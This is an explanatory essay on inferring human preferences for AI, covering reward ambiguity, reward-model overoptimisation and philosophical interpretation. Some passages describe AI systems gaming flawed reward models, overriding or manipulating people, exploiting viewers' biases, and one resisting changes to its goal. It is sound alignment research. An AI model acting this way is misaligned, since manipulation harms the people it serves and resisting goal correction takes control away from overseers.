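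A researcher can calculate the true regret in a simulation, because they choose the simulated person's reward function. *Human irrationality* describes experiments with such simulations, which pair different types of irrational people with correct and incorrect models of them. These experiments can show how much a wrong model matters. But the ranking of assumptions depends on which simulated people the researcher includes, and the one-error rule will look good if the population mostly obeys it.

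Each attempt to justify an assumption thus requires another one. Armstrong suggests in *Normative assumptions* asking people when their expressed regret was genuine, which requires assuming that their answers are reliable. Those answers could be checked against signs in the body, but only by assuming that the signs are reliable too. Armstrong asks whether the assumptions give a good definition of a person's reward "according to our judgment", and doesn't claim that they can be proved.

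Stopping at human judgement may be reasonable. Almost everyone would reject the one-success rule as a description of how people shop, and designers can act on that agreement without deriving it from anything else. The choice is harder when two assumptions both seem reasonable.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) discuss such a case in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. In another group, which read the same result as "400 people will die", only 22% did. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

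One principle is that what is best for a person doesn't depend on how someone words the question. Another is that people are the best judges of what is good for them, so their choice is right under either wording. Both are attractive, but they conflict whenever a change of wording changes the choice. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that the theorist has to choose between them before inferring any preferences. They regard these principles as values that the theorist endorses, and propose studying which ones are compatible, as social choice theorists do with rules for combining people's preferences. A search could help by showing where two principles lead to different advice.

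### Two bits are not enough

A more modest plan is to use the search only to rule out the obviously degenerate pairs. Armstrong has remarked that two bits of information (the answers to two yes-or-no questions) are enough to exclude them all. One rule could require the planner to respond to the reward function, which excludes the indifferent planner. Another could forbid a reward function that merely restates the policy, which excludes the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. But Armstrong expects other pairs that are almost as degenerate to satisfy these rules, and excluding those takes more information.

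The bakery example shows this on a small scale. The indifferent planner buys a croissant whatever Maya likes. Removing it leaves 15 planners for each taste. The 9 planners most similar to it buy a croissant under two of the tastes and something else under the third. Each of these fits two tastes, so removing them as well leaves 9 planners for each taste. The remaining planners all respond to what Maya likes, but the three tastes are still tied.

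The number of near-copies grows quickly with the number of situations, because hybrids of the degenerate pairs can divide up the situations in more ways. If an explanation can treat each situation in the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy way, there are 3^10 = 59,049 explanations for a person who faces 10 situations, and about 3.5 billion for 20. In both cases, only three are the pure degenerate pairs that the two bits removed.

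One broad rule could forbid all the hybrids by banning these three treatments in every situation, but it would also exclude sensible explanations in which Maya does a few things purely from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann note that most proposals they have heard for repairing simplicity came from a wish to get around the theorem rather than from a principled account of planners and rewards.

The two-bits remark is a problem for designers who exclude bad explanations one at a time, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo's Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, under which a search from shortest to longest finds the sensible pair first.

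### How quickly the list grows

Maya's Saturday involves only one decision, but a person who can be in 10 states and choose among 4 actions in each has 4^10 (1,048,576) possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so with only three reward functions there are 4^30 planners, or about 10^18. A computer that checked a billion planners a second would need about 37 years to check them all.

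Fixing the observed policy first greatly shortens the search. Each reward function then has 4^20 compatible planners, and the same computer could go through all three sets in under an hour. But adding a fourth reward function raises the time to about 146 years. Three reward functions are also far too few. If each of the 40 combinations of state and action can have a reward of −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^19 reward functions, and the number of planners has about 7 × 10^19 digits.

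For simple assumptions, a formula can replace the list. For example, one line of arithmetic gives the count of 199 planners for the bakery with 100 options. Assumptions about real psychology, such as how strongly a craving depends on the time of day, rarely allow this.

Another way to save time when searching through computer programs is to discard duplicates. A baseline model in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) builds programs in order of size and, whenever several behave identically, keeps only the shortest. This is safe for programs that compute the same planner, but applying it to whole planner-reward pairs would be a serious mistake. All compatible pairs produce the same behaviour, so the search would keep the shortest and discard the rest, including the alternatives that designers need to compare. It would select a pair by simplicity without anyone having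 decided to use that criterion.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a language model writes theories of human thinking as short Python programs and revises them according to how well they predict people's choices. These systems can explore far more theories than researchers could by hand. But Jagadish and colleagues warn that the search can produce different programs that behave indistinguishably, and that it can't find any theory that its language for describing theories can't express. They compare the danger to Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. In their plan, people still define what counts as an explanation.

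Most existing methods avoid the search by assuming a planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that reward inference has traditionally relied on one specific model of behaviour, known in advance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most algorithms assume the person acts optimally, acts with Boltzmann rationality, or maximises reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible. One reason for the last model is that people with limited abilities may avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. All three models treat people as broadly competent, so in the bakery example they would favour the explanation that the person likes croissants.

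Even a flexible search may depend on a starting point that assumes the person is competent. In one method from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, a neural network learns the planner and the reward function together. Shah and colleagues first trained the network to plan optimally, to keep it away from the negated explanation, and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. If they had started with a network trained to minimise reward, the same process could have fitted the behaviour equally well while inferring the reverse of every preference.

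## How leftover ambiguity leads to regret and misaligned behaviour

An app that is unsure what Maya wants does no harm until it acts. The bound that Armstrong and Mindermann use gives the worst-case regret, but not how often regret comes close to it. Much of the practical evidence comes from reward models, the learned reward functions that score a chatbot's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

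### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. A good result shows that the model is accurate on average for answers like those in the data. But training a chatbot against the reward model favours whatever answers score highest, including kinds that the data hardly cover.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret if the data cover every action in every state. But they also prove that for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic data sets for which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret.

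The calculation for a single choice is short. Suppose the average error over the data is ε, and the rarest option makes up a share m of the data. The system picks a worse option only if it overrates that option, underrates the best one, or both. Together these two errors must be at least as large as the regret, and they can't add up to more than ε/m. Therefore

regret ≤ ε / m

Suppose Maya could also get home by crossing a railway line, which is dangerous and worth −20 points to her. One in 1,000 walks in the app's data crosses the line. The app's reward function is right about every other walk but gives this one 2 points. The average error is only 22/1,000, or 0.022 points. The best walk is worth 1 point, so an app that recommends the highest-scoring walk sends her across the railway, and her regret is 21 points. To guarantee a regret of at most 1 point, the average error would have to be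 0.001 points or less.

A chatbot has far more options than Maya. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word strings, so the rarest makes up at most 10^−40 of any dataset. The reassuring half of the theorem still holds, but no realistic reward model could meet its condition.

Good results from one agent don't guarantee that a learned reward function will work for another. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned reward functions can fail when researchers reuse them to train new agents from scratch. Most earlier work had judged a reward function by the performance of the agent that learned alongside it.

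### How hard the system optimises

The usual precaution is to penalise a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Developers measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities match the old ones and grows as they move apart. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(learned reward / λ)

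Suppose Maya's app originally recommends the bakery walk on 50% of evenings, the direct road on 49.9% and the railway line on 0.1%. The learned rewards for these routes are 1, −1 and 2, respectively.

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of the railway line | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 20.5 |

A little optimisation helps Maya, because the app mostly stops recommending the direct road. With a weaker penalty, the error about the railway line outweighs everything the app got right.

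Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under such penalties. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimising a flawed reward model instead of a perfect one. The loss depends on exp(error/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, so its sensitivity to errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

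They also prove that, when rewards are bounded, a small enough error over the original model's answers keeps the loss small. The bound on the loss is the error times a constant, which in the worst case is exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute reward. If M is 1 and λ is 0.1, the constant is nearly 5 billion. The true loss may be far smaller, but a developer would need an almost perfect reward model to get a useful guarantee at that setting.

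The formula describes a chatbot that training has optimised perfectly. In experiments on summarisation and safety, three common training methods fell well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and distance, so the formula may not predict exactly how they respond to a flawed reward. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to the best trade-off, but sometimes needed almost 10,000 answers per question.

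Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace part of the problem to comparisons, which record which answer people prefer but not by how much. They argue that a reward model can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly and still have unlimited error. Some of this error is harmless, since adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change which answer is chosen. But when all raters prefer the same answer, they make no random errors that could be used to estimate how strong the preference is, so a score gap of 50 points fits the comparisons about as well as a gap of 500.

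### Reward models that agree on the test

Two reward models can pass the same test and still give their highest scores to different answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this with T5, an early family of language models. They trained five copies of T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determines each copy's starting weights and the sample of text it learns from. They then turned each copy into five reward models, again changing only the seed, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and model size.

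On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. The disagreements grew as the researchers optimised a chatbot against one of the models.

An obvious remedy is to average the scores of an ensemble of reward models, so that one model's mistake counts for less. For summaries, a larger reward model judged how often the selected summary was better than one from the system before optimisation.

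| Reward model used to select the answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models built on the same copy of T5 | 87.3% |
| Five models built on different copies | 90% |

The judge had learned from the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors. With a separate language model as judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but more of the heavily optimised systems had got worse.

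Ensembles also failed when all their members made the same mistake. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After training against an ensemble, the chatbot used lists in roughly half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length when the system optimised for quality. When it optimised for factual accuracy, they lost many of their numbers, because a vague summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong.

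Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved why averaging has this limit. The random part of the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reward models, so 100 models have about a tenth of the random error of one. As models are added, the chatbot's behaviour approaches what it would be if trained on their long-run average score. If that average is biased, adding models doesn't remove the bias. So although disagreement between reward models is good evidence that the data left something open, agreement is weak evidence that the data settled it, because the models may share a bias.

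Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found similar variation in newer models. Ten reward models trained with identical settings and data gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. These scores overstate the disagreement, because adding the same constant to all of a model's scores for a question doesn't change how it ranks the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of this effect by adding a training term that kept scores near zero.

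Banerjee and colleagues propose penalising a system more for moving towards options whose scores are uncertain. In a simulated choice among three options, the worst one had the least certain score and often looked like the best. Optimising while ignoring uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and accounting for it reduced that chance to 0.15%. The example assumes that errors are independent and that their typical size is known, so it doesn't cover shared mistakes like the taste for lists. Accounting for uncertainty also brings smaller gains when the scores are accurate.

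Reward models can share mistakes that come from the language model they are built on. An earlier study had two reward models from one developer, trained on the same comparisons, score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models on 54 such questions. On average, the ten top-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five words about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

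They then trained their own reward models on the two families with identical settings. The gap narrowed during training, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That amount did not close the gap between either family and a third, Alibaba's Qwen. In another team's reward models, whose training method was designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

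The bias can also favour answers from related models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of the data they were trained on.

None of this measures regret, because nobody has established whether the raters would prefer "Love" or "Freedom". Ordinary comparison data also provide the least information about one-word answers to unusual questions, which makes these answers a good test of what else influences the learned reward function. When several reward functions fit the comparisons, the base model helps determine which one the developers get, so it acts as a normative assumption that they may not know they have made.

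### When changing the person pays

A system can also earn more reward by changing the person it serves. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that makes a single decision, either to leave a person alone or to override them so that the person acts to maximise a different reward function that the system chooses. Overriding covers anything from manipulative advertising to drug injections and coercive brain surgery.

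There are then two possible explanations for an overridden person's behaviour. Either the system has forced them to act against their unchanged reward function, or they really want something new once the override has happened. Both predict the same behaviour before and after the override, so watching the person can't rule out the second. A sensible prior gives the second explanation a very low probability, but not necessarily zero.

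As an illustration, suppose a rational person who is left alone gets 0.5 from their true reward function. The system assigns a probability of 1% to the second account. It finds an alternative so easy to satisfy that the person would get 1 from it, and pursuing that alternative leaves them with 0.499 by their original standards. The expected rewards are

- leave the person alone: 0.5
- override the person: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499 = 0.504

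The system overrides the person for a gain of 0.004, although it is 99% sure that this makes them slightly worse off.

The person loses only 0.001 by their original standards. At a probability of 1%, the system would not override the person if doing so left them with less than about 0.495. But it can search every possible reward function for one that is easy enough to satisfy, and a less careful prior would let it accept larger losses. At a probability of 10%, for example, it would override the person even if they kept only 0.45.

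The incentive to override is stronger when the person is irrational. Suppose the person makes mistakes and gets only 0.4 when left alone. The same override now gains 0.104 instead of 0.004. Even if the system is certain that overriding never changes what people want, it can gain 0.1 by turning this person into a flawless maximiser of their own reward function, so in this case removing all the ambiguity would not remove the incentive. If Maya has the craving, an app that could erase it would raise the value of her evening from −4 to −1, with or without her consent.

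The main objection is that the model doesn't account for self-determination. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone as putting them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. By this definition, leaving an ordinary person to make their own mistakes counts as overriding them, but secretly rewiring them into a perfect maximiser doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the model doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

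Designers could add such a value. If making one's own decisions is worth 0.2, the override in the example is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.299, or about 0.31, and the system leaves both people alone. If it is worth only 0.05, the system still rewires the irrational person, because 0.45 is more than 0.4. The outcome depends on the size of this value, and designers can't infer it from the behaviour of people whom nobody has overridden.

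### Knowing someone's biases

Recommendation systems can influence people in milder ways. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that such a system is more dangerous if it has learned a person's biases than if it has learned their preferences. A system that has learned only the preferences has to offer the person something they like to achieve its objective, while one that has learned only the biases has to exploit them.

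They simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video relate to preferences, such as genre and characters, and five to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let D be the squared distance between the video and what the user likes, and T the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then

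probability of watching to the end = exp(−D − T)

value of watching to the user = 10 − 100 × D

Doing something else is worth 0, so a video benefits the user only if D is below 0.1. Suppose one video has a D of 0.05 and a T of 0.7. The user would gain 5 points by watching it but has only a 47% chance of finishing it. A second video has a D and a T of 0.12. The user would lose 2 points by watching it but has a 79% chance of finishing it, so the system recommends the second video.

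The averages over 150 simulated users followed the same pattern. A system that knew both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish 77% of its videos and left them with a reward of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but their reward was about +3.

Two other systems were each given half of this information and were equally good at keeping people watching. The one given users' preferences did less harm at first, but more as it learned their irrationalities. The one given their irrationalities did the most harm at first, then less as it learned what they liked. Both moved towards the result of the system given all the information, so withholding information about irrationalities only delays the harm if the system's goal stays the same.

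The ranking also depends on the normative assumption that only preferences count towards the user's reward, even though preferences and tricks have the same effect on viewing in this model. Many viewers enjoy a cliffhanger, and for them the model classifies a pleasure as a weakness, much as Evans and colleagues did with Alice's doughnuts. Gorman and Armstrong note that exploitation might also be worse than neutral. They cite a field experiment in which some clicks came from people who could not find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would cause more of that frustration.

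A system that models human error to work out what people want also gains knowledge that makes it easier to manipulate them. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) advises teaching systems preferences labelled as preferences. But people have to supply those labels, and they make errors in labelling too.

Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to try some normative assumptions, see what the system does and then revise the assumptions. The danger is greatest before the last revision, when the system is still pursuing the wrong goal while learning more about how people behave. If it becomes powerful during that period, it may have a reason to prevent further changes to its goal.

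### When the harm is small

Many learned rewards nevertheless work well. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can perform well on many well-specified problems, and the Google Maps system improved its recommendations without anyone settling what a preference is. Lazzati and Metelli observe that reward learning has succeeded mainly in imitating people and in designing rewards for a known task, and they identify partial identifiability as the main obstacle to other uses. An imitator stays close to the behaviour in its data, where the reward functions that fit can differ least. These successes are therefore weaker evidence about systems that will act in unfamiliar situations.

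Ambiguity also does no harm when it doesn't affect the best action, as when the bakery route was best whether Maya valued a pastry at 3 points or 4. Under the rule in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an assistant should act if some action is acceptable under every remaining possibility, and ask only if each possibility has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them. If no flat meets a group's budget and commute limits, asking about preferences is pointless, and the assistant should propose the least burdensome permitted change to the limits.

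They tested language models on 4,320 tasks of this kind, including scheduling meetings and allocating objects. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted without asking or changing anything, as were 468 of the 551 mistakes by Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet. Both models usually responded correctly, and most of their mistakes were unnecessary questions or proposals, which waste time but rarely do serious damage.

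Clearer instructions about the form of the answer removed many of these mistakes. On a second set of paired tasks, where only one task in each pair called for intervention, GPT-6-Astra got both right in 76.67% of pairs with the original instructions and 98.33% with explicit ones. However, these tasks specify which preferences are possible, and the ones about missing preferences leave only two possible rankings. The results show that a model can reason well about a given feasible set, but not that it could construct the right one from a person's behaviour.

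Continued correction can reduce the harm further. The railway error persists because walks across the line are rare in the data. If the app recommends one and Maya complains, the next round of training includes the option that the reward function got wrong. Christiano and colleagues found evidence for this in the video game Pong. When they collected all their comparisons before training instead of during it, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

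This works if the first mistake is survivable, the person notices it and the system still accepts corrections. Maya would notice a railway line. But if she has the craving, she may complain whenever the app sends her straight home, and each complaint will teach it to send her back to the bakery.

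## Would looking inside the mind remove the ambiguity?

Maya's complaints can't show whether an app has denied her something she wants or merely frustrated a craving, but her brain might. If the two explanations differ in some fact about her brain, observers of her behaviour are only missing information, which a good enough scanner could supply. If they don't, there may be no single answer to find.

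### What behaviour leaves open about an agent's beliefs

Behaviour can be a poor guide to what an agent will do in a new environment, even when the observer knows what the agent wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an observer who has watched an AI system in one environment and wants to predict its choices in another. The observer knows the system's goal, which is to maximise a given score between 0 and 1. The system chooses whatever scores best according to its world model, an internal picture of what causes what. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of every option in the first environment.

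In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The hospital wants to use the system for patients taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had. Two world models fit all the original data but lead to opposite choices.

| Patients | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
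|---|---|---|
| Already at that level (40% of the data) | 50% | 100% |
| At other levels (60% of the data) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by one world model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by the other world model | 80% | 40% |

The data contain no record of how the other 60% would respond at the new level. In the worst case for B, it fails for all of them and A works for all of them. B then succeeds for 40% of patients and A for 20% + 60% = 80%. In symbols, the lowest possible gap between B and A is

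P(at that level and B works) + P(at that level and A fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

By the same reasoning, B could be better than A by as much as 0.8. Since the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of the original patients had been at the new level, with the same success rates, the lowest gap would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could be sure the system would choose B.

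Bellot and colleagues prove that this bound is exact, so no other analysis of the same behaviour could improve on it. Watching the system in more environments can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no behaviour rules out any choice. The range also widens when the goal is uncertain. Suppose the system has learned to pursue its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. The guaranteed minimum for B's lead then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea of health relates to the official measure, the minimum is −1, so the bound gives no information.

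This is a clear case of missing information. The system has one world model, and anyone who could read it would know which treatment the system will choose.

### The poker player

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice's beliefs and goal are both unknown. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her two kings and the cards on the table give her a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money already in the pot. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Armstrong's earlier *Poker example* sets out the combinations of beliefs and goals.

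| | She thinks Bob has the tens | She thinks he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Fold | Call |
| She wants Bob | Call | Fold |

Alice calls. That rules out two of the four combinations, but it doesn't rule out either belief or either goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that Alice is running one of two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, so the call alone can't reveal what Alice wants. Reading the program can, because she clearly wants money if she is running the first and Bob if she is running the second.

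In practice, an observer could also watch how Alice responds to Bob's flirting, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts this, but the impossibility theorem implies that an agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly as if it wanted money. People dismiss that agent only because it doesn't fit their idea of a human being.

### Why the labels are the hard part

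Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent does in any situation but can't see how. White-box access also shows every part and connection of the internal mechanism. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows what each part does, with the parts correctly labelled as "beliefs" or "preferences". People have a mixture of black-box and structured access to one another, because they see behaviour from outside but also have a built-in theory of what it means, such as when someone's face freezes on a public stage.

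Complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, because many mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Even if the mechanism is fully known, an observer still has to decide which parts to label as beliefs and which as preferences. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing between mechanisms, but not for choosing the labels. If an agent has a beliefs module and a preferences module that feed into a module for choosing actions, swapping the first two labels leaves the diagram just as simple. An observer could also shrink those two modules to mere wires and count everything else as part of choosing actions. This labelling is essentially the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the modules begin and end.

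The poker programs were easy to read because their variables had helpful names. Without the names, we can see only that the second program calculates a number from Bob's behaviour and calls if that number is below one half. Alice is calling in order to lose if the number is her own chance of winning, and in order to win if it is Bob's. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and her goal depends entirely on what the number means.

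*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests how an observer might work out what a component of Alice's program represents. Suppose the component responds to Bob's confidence and can learn. If its output for confident behaviour rises after Bob looks confident and then reveals a strong hand, it is probably tracking the strength of his hand. This interpretation would be more plausible if the output also depended on Alice's own cards in a sensible way. The more connections a component has to the world, the fewer interpretations of it make sense.

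But this test relies on the component learning correctly, and people's beliefs are sometimes badly wrong. In the same post, Armstrong imagines Alice playing Codenames, a game in which her partner gives a one-word clue to a card on the table. Bob says "aquatic", meaning the card "Dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". Her model of how Bob associates words gets worse with every round. She may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or losing on purpose with an excellent one. Armstrong would call it an honest mistake if the faulty component belonged to a larger model that Alice used whenever she saw Bob or thought about him. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies on a view of what models of people are normally for.

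Other assumptions can narrow down the possible labels. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that changes with every glance out of the window is probably not a preference. Armstrong thinks people have to supply such assumptions explicitly, since observation alone can at best reveal the mechanism without its labels.

### Preferences as an onlooker's summary

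One reader of Armstrong's account of the three levels doubted that the mechanism contained anything to label as a preference. It might contain quantities a, b, c and d, while preferences are a function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers calculate. For Maya, these quantities might be her blood sugar, her memory of the last pastry, the smell from the shop and her mood. "How much Maya wants a pastry" would then be a summary of these quantities and not a separate item in her brain.

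Armstrong replied that such a summary is itself a labelled model in the observer's head, and that one labelling may be clearer or more useful than another. The reader also noted that a program could calculate a quantity called "preferences", delete it immediately and behave as before. Finding something in the mechanism that matches the label is therefore not enough, because it also has to influence what the agent does.

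A summary can still be useful. Another commenter pointed out that a description of a hockey match works better if it separates what each team wants from how it plays, because it then needs only one change when the teams switch ends. Since this separation makes prediction easier, an AI system might arrive at the idea of preferences by itself. Armstrong thought this was possible but doubted that the best division for prediction would also be the one that people care about.

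If preferences are a summary, a scanner would still be useful because it could measure a, b, c and d, but somebody would have to choose f. Two choices of f might lead to the same advice about Maya's usual walk but different advice if a new drug changed her blood sugar.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers worked on this problem decades before AI researchers did. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis is asking how far the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could do this in practice. He assumes that nothing beyond the physical facts helps determine the mental ones, so two physically identical Karls could not want different things. Any question about Karl's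 mind that the physical facts leave open therefore has no answer.

Even with all these facts, the interpreter needs principles that connect them to beliefs and desires. Lewis lists six, and two matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent him as believing and wanting what he ought to, by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who looks for a theory that makes the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

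Rationalization alone would allow the greedy explanation, in which Maya values whatever she does and never makes a mistake. Charity excludes this explanation, because hardly anyone has a basic desire to perform exactly the actions on some list. Charity also counts against the negated explanation, in which Maya wants long cold walks without pastries and always fails to get them. It therefore serves as a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only behaviour, but Lewis's interpreter can examine the whole brain and still needs charity.

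Lewis refines charity to allow for differences in experience. Karl's desires should follow from roughly the same basic values as the interpreter's, given what Karl believes, and his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel. This version doesn't settle how to interpret Maya's craving. The interpreter knows people who love pastries and people who regret eating them, and could attribute either attitude to Maya without being uncharitable.

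Lewis accepts that some cases have no definite answer, because no interpretation satisfies all the principles and different compromises are equally good. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief, which closely resemble Maya's craving. But he refuses to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. He presents this as a declaration of faith. For an AI designer, it amounts to advice to keep adding assumptions, and it leaves open where they should come from.

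According to *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Davidson tolerates more indeterminacy. He compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison fits harmless ambiguity, such as a choice of units, but not two explanations that lead to Maya taking different roads.

The same paper argues that the method fails even for a perfectly consistent person, if the interpreter uses existing decision theories to infer beliefs and desires from choices. In the theory that Lewis and Davidson both used, choices determine only the product of how likely an outcome seems and how good it would be. A consistent person might think snow in London and a successful career more likely than snow in Copenhagen and a successful career, yet her preferences would fit the opposite order equally well. Stricter theories avoid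 this ambiguity, but they require a complete set of preferences about impossible acts, such as one with the same result whether or not a meteorite has wiped out humanity, and no real person has such a set.

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) defends Lewis and thinks critics have misunderstood how his theory uses such decision-theoretic results. On Elliott's reading, Lewis requires people to be only roughly rational, and he thinks people assign contents to brain states to keep track of what those states cause, rather than finding the content of a desire written in the brain. People assign numbers to temperatures in much the same way. It is a fact that a kettle is hotter than a teacup, even though the kettle contains no numeral.

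This counts in favor of the onlooker's summary, since a summary can describe something real. But everyday psychology is less exact than a thermometer. Elliott notes that Lewis expected it to provide few definite answers about unusual cases, because people rarely need them. An AI system with new powers to change people's lives could create many such cases.

Lewis later decided that interpreting Karl required looking beyond his own brain. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) describes a faulty pocket calculator. In every working calculator of that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. The state means the same in the faulty one, even though it has unusual effects there. Similarly, a brain state that works as a desire for fame in most people is a desire for fame in Karl, even if it works oddly in him. On this view, scanning only Maya's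 brain would not be enough, because what the scanned states mean would depend on other people's brains. If several schemes of interpretation fit humanity equally well but disagree about Maya, Lewis suggests either accepting only what they agree on or, more daringly, attributing to her everything that any of them does.

### Preferences that people construct

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a different reason why a scanner might find no preference to read. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In their three-stage model, a person first evaluates the options in separate respects, such as beauty, health or honesty. The person then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, in a way that depends on the context, and finally decides what to do.

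The weighing may have no result, which leaves the person with incomplete preferences. Someone might have to choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good. If the options were equally good, a small pay rise in one country would settle the choice, but it might not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments showing that people have such gaps in their preferences. An AI system that assigned each country a single number would attribute to the person a preference or a tie that they didn't have.

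The students whose bids followed their social security numbers may be another example. If they constructed a price only when asked, looking inside their minds beforehand would have revealed influences, such as an interest in gadgets, but no price.

A person's reasons can be stable even when the prices they put on things are arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful" and "healthy", as part of a more structured model of how people reason. A system with information about why Maya buys pastries could better guess what she would want on an unfamiliar street than one with only a record of how often she buys them.

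### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a person's preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. People's preferences change and conflict across contexts, so "do what Maya prefers" is not a definite instruction. They propose that each system should follow standards suited to its social role and agreed on by everyone with a stake in it. A general assistant, for example, would aim to meet the standards for a good assistant.

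For narrow roles, this can avoid the problem. The people affected might agree that a navigation app should offer safe routes to the destination the user enters, describe them accurately and ignore desserts. The app wouldn't need to determine whether a pastry is worth 3 points or −2. Maya might still walk past the bakery and regret it, but she would have chosen the route herself.

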